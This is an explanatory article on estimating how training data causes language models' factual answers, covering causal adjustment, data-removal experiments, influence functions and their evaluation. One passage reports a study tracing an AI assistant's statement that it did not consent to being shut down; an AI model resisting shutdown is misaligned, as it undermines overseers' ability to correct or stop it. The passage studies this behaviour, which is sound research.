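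> high: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.65
>
> low: 0.80 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.55

The adjusted effect is 0.10, a fifth of the raw gap.

The formula gives the true effect only if the variables in *z* account for every way *X* and *Y* could be associated other than *X* affecting *Y*, and are not consequences of *X*. The second condition makes fame awkward to measure. If a researcher measures it by the number of documents that mention a person, every document that also names the birthplace adds to the count, so adjusting for fame can remove part of the effect under study.

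Each group must also include both people with high co-occurrence and people with low co-occurrence. If all 500 famous people had high co-occurrence, the data wouldn't show how the model does on famous people with low co-occurrence. This is a risk with web text, which rarely mentions a famous person thousands of times without giving a birthplace. Comparing published models trained on different corpora doesn't help much either, because mostly the same facts are common in each corpus. Kandpal and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.95 between the document counts in C4 and the Pile.

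### A causal graph for factual answers

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) used the backdoor formula to estimate the effects of training data without retraining any models. They studied BERT and related models, an older type of language model that uses the words on both sides of a blank to fill it in, with prompts like "Marie Curie was born in ___". The facts came from a public database, and the training corpus was English Wikipedia plus a collection of books.

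They tested three explanations of how a model chooses its answer:

- **Exact match.** The model says "Warsaw" because that exact sentence was in its training data.
- **Pattern and object.** The model gives the place that most often follows "was born in", whoever the person is.
- **Subject and object.** The model gives the place that appears most often with "Marie Curie", whatever the sentence asks. For Curie this could well be Paris, where she spent her career.

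Elazar and colleagues drew a *causal graph* to decide what to adjust for. This is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In their graph, the facts of the world determine how often a subject and an object appear together. The fact, the co-occurrence count and the pattern (a wording such as "X was born in Y") produce a sentence, and sentences make up the dataset. The dataset produces the model, and the model and the prompt produce the answer. Leaving out an arrow also means assuming that one variable does not directly affect another.

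A standard algorithm uses the graph to identify which variables to hold fixed for each explanation. Elazar and colleagues then paired each case with a similar one in which the supposed cause was absent.

| Explanation | Comparison case | Variables in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Same fact, in a wording absent from the corpus | Pattern, fact, subject–object count |
| Pattern and object | Same prompt, next most frequent object for the pattern | Whether the full sentence is in the corpus |
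| Subject and object | Same prompt, next most frequent object for the subject | Subject–object count, in five bands |

The subject–object test also needed prompts about other relations. For "X is a product of Y", the team wrote alternatives such as "X was sold to Y", which call for the same kind of answer but rarely the same one. A model that completes both prompts about the browser Safari with "Apple" may be relying on the pair of names regardless of the verb. The team wrote 194 such patterns for 35 relations.

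They applied the method to 32 models: two sizes of BERT, 25 versions of BERT trained with different seeds, four sizes of ALBERT, and a version of RoBERTa that they trained themselves because the original's data was not public. The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points.

| Model | Exact match | Pattern and object | Subject and object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
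| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| BERT, 25 seeds (average) | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
| ALBERT, four sizes (range) | 4.24 to 6.32 | 3.10 to 8.15 | 13.95 to 16.52 |
| RoBERTa-base | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |

If the graph is right, the figure of 18.54 for BERT-base means that the model is 18.54 points more likely to give an object as its answer because that object is the one found most often with the subject. The results varied little between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.58 to 1.18 points. RoBERTa learned from the same text as BERT, but the sizes of its two co-occurrence effects were roughly reversed, so the effect of a count depends on the training recipe as well as the corpus. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the difference may be because BERT and ALBERT also trained on a task about pairs of sentences, which RoBERTa did not.

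The averages also hide large differences between relations. Across the 25 seeds, the subject–object effect averaged 57.64 points for capital cities but only 1.93 for places of birth. For a question like the one about Curie, the method therefore finds almost no sign that the model names the place that appeared most often with the person in training. This doesn't show that the model has learned her birthplace properly, because, as Elazar and colleagues note, an effect can be small when the model has generalised well, when it hasn't learned the facts, or when it uses some other shortcut.

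As a check, they ran the same calculation on models with random weights, which had learned nothing from the corpus. The subject–object effects were all within half a point of zero, but the pattern–object effects ranged from −3.52 to 3.58, so the 3.10-point effect for the smallest ALBERT model could be an artefact of the method.

### What the graph leaves out

The calculation's accuracy depends on the graph, which Elazar and colleagues drew by hand and revised until they agreed. They acknowledge that the method requires a strong and untestable assumption that they have observed every variable affecting both the supposed cause and the outcome.

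The design controls for the subject's fame by comparing the same subject with two different objects, such as Barack Obama with Chicago and with Washington. But the graph has no variable for how common the object is overall. A large city appears in many documents, including documents about any given person, and is also a good guess when a model doesn't know the answer.

Suppose that in both fame groups of the invented example, about three quarters of the people with high co-occurrence were born in large cities, compared with about a quarter of those with low co-occurrence. Suppose also that co-occurrence has no effect on the model's accuracy. For famous people, accuracy is 0.95 if they were born in a large city and 0.75 if they were not. For obscure people, the corresponding figures are 0.45 and 0.25. These figures reproduce all four accuracies in the table. A researcher who adjusted for fame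 but not birthplace would report an effect of 0.10 when the true effect was zero.

Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain away a result. Elazar and colleagues left it for future work.

The exact-match test also cannot hold the wording fixed, as the formula requires, because any one corpus either contains a given sentence or does not. The test therefore compares different wordings of the same fact, and one may be easier for the model than the other.

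Matching cases closely and then intervening can strengthen such a study. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) did both for a question of grammar. English speakers say "donated the books to the library" but not "donated the library the books". They could avoid the second form because they often hear "donated" in the first, or merely because they often hear the verb. The two frequencies usually rise together, so the study compared 20 verbs that have a dominant alternative construction with 20 that don't, matched on overall frequency and four other properties. The model Llama 2 7B assigned higher surprisal to the unusual form than to the usual one, by 2.36 bits per word for the verbs with a dominant alternative and 0.91 for the others. Fine-tuning models on text with altered frequencies then shifted their preferences in the direction the first explanation predicts.

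Other experiments vary the statistics of the pretraining data. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) identifies three phases in how models learn to compare two entities. In its controlled experiments, the make-up of the pretraining data determined which phases appeared and when.

### Removing the mentions and training again

Nadkarni and colleagues, whose procedure for editing training data came up earlier, directly tested the role of co-occurrence in learning facts, using Olmo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Because the developers had published the training data in its original order along with snapshots of the models, the researchers could go back to an early snapshot, edit the next batch of documents and repeat that stretch of training. Each stretch was short, with 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger.

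For each stretch, they picked facts that the model got wrong at all earlier snapshots but got right at the end of the stretch and kept getting right until a chosen later point in training. They then tried replacing every document that mentioned both the subject and the object of such a fact (0.5% to 4.7% of the batch) and, separately, every document that mentioned either of them (17.3% to 43.7%). They repeated each run five times because even identical runs gave slightly different results when spread over many processors.

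Replacing the documents that mentioned both a fact's subject and its object made the models less accurate on these facts, which confirms that co-occurrence has an effect. But accuracy remained 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above that of always giving the most common answer for each relation. Replacing the documents that mentioned either the subject or the object stopped the models from learning the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so the losses did not come from general damage to the models.

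They also tried the reverse, moving documents that mentioned both into an earlier batch. The models then learned more of the facts early, but not all of them.

A model can learn a fact even when no document in the latest batch names both parts of it. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned part of the fact from earlier batches, or combined information from several documents. For example, one page might say that Curie grew up in the city where Chopin studied, and another that Chopin studied in Warsaw. Editing one short stretch of training cannot distinguish these explanations and shows little about the finished model.

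The same procedure worked for a social bias. Models are often better at working out whom a pronoun refers to when its gender fits the stereotype of a profession. Nadkarni and colleagues swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned the relevant professions. This reduced the bias in both models, and more in the smaller one.

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, used a program to replace the name of each person, place or organisation it recognised in the whole corpus with a numbered label that stayed the same throughout a document. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the original text and one on the anonymised text, and fine-tuned both on example questions. When models with 1.7 billion parameters had to answer from memory, the one trained on the original text scored 34.7% on the LAMA test of facts, and the one trained on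 the anonymised text scored 3.9%. Training on eight times as much text gave almost the same result, 33.8% against 3.7%.

The anonymised models could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 48.5% on LAMA under this condition, compared with 43.2% for its counterpart. The collapse in recall therefore doesn't reflect a general loss of ability.

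The experiment by Cohen and colleagues is weaker evidence about learning than it looks, because they anonymised the test questions as well as the training text. A model asked where "PERSON1" was born can only guess, whatever it has learned. The experiment therefore can't show how much the model would know about Marie Curie if asked about her by name. It might know a little, since the anonymising program missed 10% to 13% of names. Anonymising also removes every mention of a person, with or without a birthplace, so the experiment can't separate the effect of co-occurrence from the effect of the person being mentioned at all.

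### Facts that survive without co-occurrence

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the supporting text for facts from a whole corpus had surprisingly little effect on accuracy. The team trained small models from scratch on English Wikipedia, with and without the sentences that named both parts of a fact. They also removed sentences that named only one part, unless that part had at least 30,000 mentions. On 3,221 facts whose two parts appeared together at least ten times in the corpus, accuracy fell by 3.2 points, from 20.5%. On a different corpus, with 601 such facts, it fell by 3.7 points, from 18.8%.

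These results seem to conflict with those of Nadkarni and colleagues, who completely prevented learning by removing every mention. But Sindlinger and colleagues left in the separate mentions of very common entities such as France, from which a model can learn which answers are likely. Their test also included facts that a model might guess correctly, whereas Nadkarni and colleagues selected facts that the model had just learned. Sindlinger and colleagues also trained only one model per version of a corpus, so chance could account for part of such a small difference.

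Some facts became easier for the model to recall. The model trained on the full corpus sometimes got the capital of the Czech Republic wrong, for example, while the one trained on less text chose "Prague". Sindlinger and colleagues explain that removing sentences about Warsaw made it a weaker rival answer to questions about other capitals. Deleting text about one fact can thus change the answer to a question about another.

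A model can also guess well from a name. Elazar and colleagues give the example of the physicist Enrico Fermi, whose Italian name makes Rome a sensible guess for his birthplace. Similarly, if many Polish names appear near "Warsaw" in the training corpus, a model might answer that Maria Skłodowska was born in Warsaw because of documents about other people, even if no document in the corpus states her birthplace.

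Models can also carry facts from one language to another. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) studies models that learned facts from English text and were then trained on Persian text. When the researchers removed only the Persian sentences naming both the subject and the object, the model still answered many of the questions correctly in Persian. It might have carried the facts over from English or learned them from the remaining Persian text. Removing all mentions of the subject kept the facts out of the Persian data more effectively. The researchers also ran a control that Kandpal and colleagues lacked, in which they removed a similar amount of unrelated text. Accuracy hardly changed, so the loss of text alone doesn't explain the results.

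If matching documents by shared names misses some that matter, a search might find more of them. Nadkarni and colleagues tried this with multiple-choice science questions, which often contain no names to count. For each question, they replaced the 1,000 documents in the batch that ranked highest in a search for the question and its correct answer. The smaller model's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 89.8% to 48.3% when they used BM25, which matches words, and to 59.4% when they used a search that compares meanings. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 25%, so in both cases the model was still learning from documents that the search had not found.

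## Estimating the effect of a training document without retraining

Measuring every document's leave-one-out effect by retraining would take about 365 million training runs for C4 alone. An *influence function* is a formula that estimates the result of such a run from the finished model. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

### Deriving the formula

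Training searches for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss over the *N* documents in the corpus:

> J(θ) = (1/N) × [L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(z_N, θ)]

L(zᵢ, θ) is the loss on document *i*, which is low when the model gives that document's tokens a high probability. Now give one document *z*, such as the Curie biography, a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ). The best weights then depend on ε. A value of +1/N amounts to adding a second copy of the biography, and −1/N amounts to removing it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, set out how to get from ε to a change in the output. In plain steps:

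1. At a minimum, the loss has no slope in any direction. The list of slopes, one per weight, is the *gradient*, written ∇. At the best weights, then, ∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0.
2. This stays true as ε changes, so the left-hand side has a rate of change of zero. At ε = 0, that gives H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0. Here H is the *Hessian*, a table that records how fast each slope of J changes as each weight moves.
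3. Solving for the shift in the weights gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ).
4. Let *f* be the loss on a query, in this case the answer "Warsaw" after "Marie Curie was born in". Multiplying the shift in each weight by the slope of *f* for that weight, and adding up the results, gives the influence:

> df/dε = −∇f(θ) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

The three factors are the query gradient, the inverse Hessian and the document gradient. Multiplying the result by −1/N gives the estimated change in the query's loss from removing the document.

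The document gradient shows which way training on the document moves each weight, and the query gradient shows how much each weight matters to the answer. If the two gradients do not overlap, the document has little influence. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the corpus. One document can barely move a weight where the loss curves steeply, because other documents hold the weight in place, but the same push moves it a long way where the loss is nearly flat.

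Suppose a model has only two weights and was trained on 1,000 documents (all numbers are invented). The loss has a curvature of 4 along the first weight and 0.5 along the second, and the Hessian's other entries are zero. The inverse Hessian therefore multiplies the first slope by 0.25 and the second by 2. The query gradient is (−1, −1), so raising either weight makes "Warsaw" more likely.

| Document | Document gradient | Query gradient × document gradient | With inverse Hessian | Change in query loss if removed |
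|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie biography | (−0.8, −0.1) | 0.90 | 0.40 | +0.00040 |
| Page on Polish chemists | (−0.2, −0.4) | 0.60 | 0.85 | +0.00085 |

The formula gives the page on Polish chemists about twice the influence of the biography, because the page acts mainly on the second weight, which the other documents barely constrain. Comparing the gradients alone would rank the biography first.

An even simpler model, with one weight *w*, allows an exact check. Each document has a number *x* and a loss of ½(*w* − *x*)², so the best *w* is the average of the numbers. For documents with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, it is 3. The curvature is 1 and the gradient for the last document is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula predicts that removing that document lowers *w* by 3/4, to 2.25. The true new average is 2. The formula underestimates the drop by a quarter because removing one document in four is not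 a tiny change. In a corpus of 1,000 such documents, the error would be 0.1% of the shift.

### Where language models break the assumptions

Step 1 holds only if training has reached a minimum. Developers usually stop well before that, while the slopes are still not zero, because further training costs money and can make the model worse on new text.

Step 3 requires the Hessian to be invertible. A large network can usually fit its data equally well with many different weight settings, so there is no unique minimum. In some directions the loss is completely flat, which means the curvature is zero and the Hessian has no inverse. Away from a minimum, the curvature can also be negative. *Steering by Influence* (2026) states that the original formula is undefined under these conditions.

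The final multiplication by −1/N assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in the document's weight, even when the document is removed completely. This is fairly safe for one page among hundreds of millions, but less so for thousands of copies of a page.

Researchers usually replace the Hessian with the *Gauss–Newton matrix* G, which is computed as if the network's outputs were a linear function of its weights and, for the standard losses, never has negative curvature. They also add a positive constant λ, called *damping*, to the curvature in every direction so that none is flat. They then use (G + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, in place of the inverse Hessian.

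The choice of λ can change the ranking. In the two-weight example, a damping of λ = 10 raises the curvatures from 4 and 0.5 to 14 and 10.5, which reduces their ratio from 8 to about 1.3. The biography then gets 0.067 and the page on chemists 0.052, so the biography moves back to first place. Very heavy damping amounts to comparing the gradients alone.

### What the repaired formula estimates

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how far these estimates are from the results of real retraining, and why. They traced the difference to five sources:

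- **Starting point.** Retraining starts from the initial weights, whereas the formula describes a small move away from the finished ones.
- **Damping.** The constant λ acts as a penalty on moving far from the finished weights.
- **Unfinished training.** If training stopped early, more training changes the model whether or not anyone removes a document.
- **Straight-line approximation.** The true response to a change in weight is curved.
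- **Approximate arithmetic.** Nobody can invert the matrix exactly for a large network.

Bae and colleagues compared influence-function estimates with actual retraining, using networks that ranged from simple classifiers to a small two-layer language model. For each network, they deleted one random training example at a time and repeated this 20 times. In the neural networks, three sources accounted for most of the difference between the estimates and the retraining results: the estimates assume that retraining starts from the already trained model rather than from scratch, they include a damping term that keeps the parameters close to their trained values, and they assume that the original training had finished. For the language model, unfinished training mattered most.

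The last two sources are true errors, but the first three arise because the formula describes a different experiment. Bae and colleagues call the outcome of that experiment the *proximal Bregman response function*. It starts from the finished weights θˢ and looks for new weights that minimise

> (average change in predictions on the training data) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The middle term favors weights that make the model worse at predicting document *z*. The other terms keep the model's predictions and weights close to what they were. A Bregman divergence measures the change in predictions, and for common losses, minimizing it has the same effect as training the model on its own original predictions instead of the true next tokens.

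The table shows the correlation between influence estimates and three measured results for networks that classify handwritten digits. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none.

| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Retraining from the finished weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
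| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions per network, the individual figures are rough, but the difference between the columns is clear. The estimate for the Curie biography describes what this model would answer if someone adjusted it to predict the biography less well while otherwise changing it as little as possible, not what a model trained without the biography would answer.

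Bae and colleagues argue that estimating the effect of a small change to the finished weights is informative enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. It is weaker evidence of how a model acquired an ability. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss reorganisations of the network during training, because these are not small changes to the finished weights.

### Making the calculation feasible

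A Hessian for 8 billion weights would have 64 billion billion entries. Even with a substitute that is easier to compute, estimating the effect of every document still requires a gradient for each one, and each gradient is as large as the model. Grosse and colleagues note that doing this for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much computation as pretraining. Methods from the past few years reduce the computation for one or both of these steps, but each discards some information.

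Before 2023, applying the inverse Hessian usually took a procedure that could run for thousands of rounds, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. The largest models studied with influence functions had 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues extended the method to 52 billion with *eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature*, or EK-FAC. It approximates the curvature of each layer separately from two small tables, one for the signals entering the layer and one for the gradients at its output. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, a full curvature table would have 16 trillion entries, while the two small ones have 17 million in total. EK-FAC then measures the curvature along each direction defined by the small tables and corrects the approximation.

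This ignores interactions between layers. Grosse and colleagues also left out the attention weights, which carry information from one token to another, and used only the weights that process each token separately. In a test on a model with about 1.6 million parameters, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that leaving out attention lowered a measure of accuracy from 0.612 to 0.523.

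To compute fewer document gradients, Grosse and colleagues tried scoring only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. But this filter misses influential text that makes a similar point in different words. For most of their analysis, they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences, a fraction of the corpus, and computed each sequence's gradient once and reused it for dozens of queries. To fit all the query gradients in memory, they stored a rank-32 approximation of each gradient matrix.

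*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) shrinks the document gradients by *random projection*. Each gradient becomes a much shorter list of numbers, each of which is a sum of all the slopes multiplied by random factors. This approximately preserves the products between gradients, and the formula uses only these products. TRAK also treats the network as a straight-line function of its weights, which turns it into a simple classifier with a well-understood leave-one-out formula. It averages the results over several models trained on random subsets of the data to smooth out differences between seeds, and sets small scores to zero.

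*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves, for a simplified setting, that TRAK may fail to distinguish an influential document from an unrelated one if the projection is too small relative to the number of weights. The largest language model that Park and colleagues studied had 300 million parameters, and they traced its answers to fine-tuning data.

**TrackStar.** Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, scored an entire pretraining corpus. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on two passes through C4, then computed a gradient for all 365 million passages. TrackStar processes each gradient as follows:

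1. It divides each slope by its typical size, so that a few weights with very large slopes don't dominate.
2. It shrinks the gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection.
3. It applies an approximate curvature correction. This also reduces the weight of patterns that all the queries share, such as the wording "is located in the following country".
4. It scales the result to a length of 1.

The score is the product of the processed query and document gradients. Without the final scaling step, the top results were often long, irrelevant passages, because these tend to have large gradients. But scaling also discards the size of a document's effect, so the scores only rank documents and do not estimate how much the answer's probability would change.

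The index of processed gradients takes up 87 TB. At the same size per document, an index for the Olmo 3 pretraining mixture would take up about 920 TB.

**Compressed gradients.** Newer methods focus on reducing storage. The slopes for one layer form a table, and if the table has a simple pattern, it can be approximated by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses this approximation to compress gradients. The version in *Follow the Gradient* (2026) stores 64 numbers per layer instead of the 1,024 in the full projected table. LoRIF compresses the curvature in a similar way. For a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, it reduced an index from 1,639 to 81 GiB, with a slightly lower quality score. The team also applied it to Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, but has not yet tested it on a full pretraining corpus,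 which would still require computing every gradient once.

*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) compresses gradients even further, using a method designed to preserve influence scores across future queries.

*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) trains a small network to reproduce influence rankings, which avoids computing a gradient for every document. The network scores documents by comparing embeddings, as in semantic search, and this is 35 times faster than computing influence on the original model. But the rankings it learns from are themselves estimates, so its scores are one step further from a causal effect.

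| Method | Largest language model | Text scored | Main information discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC (Grosse and colleagues) | 52 billion parameters | At least 10 million sequences, a fraction of the pretraining corpus | Attention weights, interactions between layers |
| TRAK | 300 million | Fine-tuning data | Detail lost in projection |
| TrackStar | 8 billion | All 365 million passages of C4 | Detail lost in projection, size of each effect |
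| LoRIF | 70 billion | 3.8 million fine-tuning examples | Detail lost in projection, all but the strongest pattern in each table |

### Following the course of training

All these methods analyze a model after training has ended, when a document that mattered early on may have left little trace. Once a model has thoroughly learned that Curie was born in Warsaw, another page stating the fact produces almost no gradient. Chang and colleagues suspect this is partly why TrackStar found fewer relevant passages for the most common facts.

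**TracIn**, which dates from 2020, uses snapshots saved during training. A training step on a document moves the weights against the document's gradient. To a first approximation, this lowers the query's loss by the learning rate times the dot product of the document's gradient and the query's. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes TracIn's score as the sum of these amounts over the snapshots. For example, if the learning rate is 0.1 and the dot products at three snapshots are 0.9, 0.4 and 0, the document scores 0.09 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.13, whereas using only the last snapshot would give a score of 0.

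TracIn leaves out the curvature of the loss, so it doesn't account for how later training changes a document's effect. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 2 along some weight and the learning rate is 0.1. Each later step then multiplies any earlier shift in that weight by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8. After ten steps, about 11% of the shift remains, but TracIn's estimate includes all of it.

*Unrolled differentiation* does track what happens to the shift, by calculating how a small change in a document's weight passes through every later training step. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out that the method doesn't require training to have converged. However, it requires a great deal of computing resources.

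*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) introduces **SOURCE**, which approximates unrolled differentiation with less computation. It divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each, so that each segment has a formula much like the influence function. It helps most when the network has not converged or has gone through several stages of training, both of which are normal for language models. However, it ignores any change in the gradients or curvature within a segment.

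MAGIC, the single-model method mentioned earlier, calculates the derivative exactly, using an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025). The algorithm works backwards through the training run, reloading or recomputing the model's state at each step. At every step, it adds up how much the weight of each document in that batch contributed to the final output. One backward pass gives the influence of every training document on one query.

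In tests that removed a random 1% of the data, *MAGIC*'s predictions almost exactly matched the results of retraining. They were less accurate when the tests removed 20%, because the method computes the slope exactly but still extrapolates in a straight line. The largest model tested had 2 billion parameters, and the tests covered only its fine-tuning.

Each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. If a model took a month to pretrain, tracing one answer would take three to five months on the same hardware. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to recover the results for many queries together.

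For the method to work, training also has to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and with standard recipes it often doesn't. One remedy is to treat the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but the method then can't estimate the influence of any document the model saw before that.

### Training on the output instead

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), by Berdoz and colleagues, reverses the procedure. Their method, DABGO, takes a text that the model has generated and trains two copies of the model on it, one to make the text more likely and the other to make it less likely. It then computes each copy's loss on every training document and ranks the documents by the difference between the two losses.

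This works because the product of two gradients is the same in either order. If a small training step on the biography makes "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" more likely, a small step on that sentence makes the biography more likely by the same amount. DABGO needs only the loss on each document, which takes less compute than a gradient, and it doesn't have to invert a Hessian. But it has to process every document again for each new output.

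The symmetry holds only for small steps and ignores curvature, so DABGO has the same weakness as a plain comparison of gradients. In the two-weight example, small steps would rank the biography first. Ranking by the absolute change also mixes documents that support the output with documents that work against it. A page that names Paris as Curie's birthplace could rank high because training on "Warsaw" makes the page less likely.

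### Abstract influences in larger models

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to look for the training sequences that most influenced an AI assistant's answers. In one answer, the assistant said that it did not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top sequences shared words with the answer but had little to do with its subject. One was a report on Israeli politics containing the phrase "continue existing". For the model with 52 billion parameters, the top sequences had a theme related to the answer, though few of the same words. They included a science-fiction scene in which a crew prepares to leave the ship's computer behind, and a story about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.

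The same pattern appeared for mathematics, programming and text in other languages. Grosse and colleagues concluded that larger models generalise more abstractly, and that the assistant's talk of survival came from imitating similar passages.

Word order limited this abstraction. A training sequence had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. On this evidence, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" should strongly support the answer "Warsaw", but "Warsaw was the birthplace of Marie Curie" should hardly support it.

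Grosse and colleagues also found that influence was spread across many training sequences. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Even so, for the eight queries whose distributions the paper plots, no single sequence had an influence above 1, the level that would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. They inferred that the model had learned these answers from many documents together.

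The models in the study were smaller than the assistant's model and had not gone through its fine-tuning. The results therefore show which pretraining text would make those smaller models more likely to produce the assistant's words. Fine-tuning may have been a more important cause of those words than the pretraining text.

### Names, guesses and facts

Chang and colleagues scored all of C4, so they could look for the source of a fact without worrying that it lay outside a sample. They traced 5,415 facts. At least one of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact in 51.5% of cases, compared with 84.5% for BM25. In a direct test, however, TrackStar's passages had more effect on the model than BM25's.

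Many of the other influential passages seem to support a good guess. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the most influential passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from an Ethiopian name. Other passages were plainly noise. The top result for the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit described a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia.

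TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often as model size and training increased. This may mean that better models rely more on text that contains the answer.

### Procedures behind reasoning

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to compare how models recall facts with how they solve simple mathematical problems. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they estimated the influence of 5 million pretraining documents on every answer to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions.

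The same documents tended to be influential for mathematical problems of the same type, such as finding the slope of a line between two points, even when the numbers differed. Different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. This overlap in influential documents was also mostly absent among questions that resembled the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, so similar wording doesn't explain it.

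Ruis and colleagues then looked for the answers themselves among the 500 most influential documents for each question.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The researchers attribute the larger model's lower figure for facts to its questions, which were more obscure. The influential documents for mathematics often contained methods rather than answers. For each of the 20 slope questions put to the larger model, the 100 most influential documents included code or equations for calculating a slope. Questions and answers from the Stack Exchange websites appeared among the most influential documents about ten times as often as expected by chance.

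These results suggest that the models had learned procedures and were not looking up stored answers. But the 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, were only a sample of the pretraining data. If 40 pages in a corpus the size of C4 stated an answer, a random sample of 5 million documents would miss all 40 more than half the time. The models could therefore have relied on rare documents that were not in the sample.

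Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the sample contained some of the answers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents that gave the result of an intermediate step but ranked outside the top 500. The models had seen these results in pretraining, but by the EK-FAC estimate the documents made little difference.

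## Testing whether influence estimates are right

Ruis and colleagues based their conclusion about arithmetic on EK-FAC scores, but nobody can tell from a score alone whether it is accurate. Researchers check scores against the results of retraining, usually after removing either random data or the highest-scoring documents. Both tests need far too much computing power for a web-scale corpus, so almost all the evidence comes from small models or fine-tuning.

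### Predicting the effect of random removals

Park and colleagues introduced the *linear datamodeling score*, or LDS, in their paper on TRAK. It measures how well influence scores predict the behaviour of models trained on random parts of the data:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each containing, say, half of the documents.
2. Train a model on each subset, preferably with several seeds, and record the average output for a query, such as the probability of "Warsaw" after "Marie Curie was born in".
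3. For each subset, add up the influence scores of the documents in it. The sum is the prediction.
4. Rank the subsets by prediction and by measured output. The LDS is the correlation between the two rankings, averaged over many queries.

A score of 1 means the predictions rank the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means they do no better than chance.

Suppose a corpus has only four documents (all numbers are invented). Their influence scores for "Warsaw" are 5 for a biography of Curie, 3 for an encyclopedia article, 1 for a page on Polish chemists and 0 for a soup recipe. There are six ways to choose half of the documents.

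| Training subset | Sum of scores | Measured probability of "Warsaw" |
|---|---|---|
| Biography, encyclopedia | 8 | 0.91 |
| Biography, chemists | 6 | 0.90 |
| Biography, recipe | 5 | 0.88 |
| Encyclopedia, chemists | 4 | 0.89 |
| Encyclopedia, recipe | 3 | 0.86 |
| Chemists, recipe | 1 | 0.40 |

Only the third and fourth subsets are in the wrong order, so the rank correlation is 0.94. But the predictions are badly wrong about the size of the changes. The sum falls by 5 between the first row and the fifth, where the probability falls by only 0.05, and by 2 between the fifth and the sixth, where the probability falls by 0.46. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that a rank correlation doesn't measure whether predicted changes have the right magnitude. A method with a high LDS may therefore be of little use for estimating how much a document contributed.

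Real scores are much lower than 0.94. Li and colleagues, who developed LoRIF, compared several methods on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), using about 120 million tokens of Wikipedia text.

| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 |
| LoRIF | 0.34 |
| LoGRA, the method that LoRIF compresses | 0.31 |
| TrackStar | 0.26 |
| Comparing gradients, without curvature | 0.06 |
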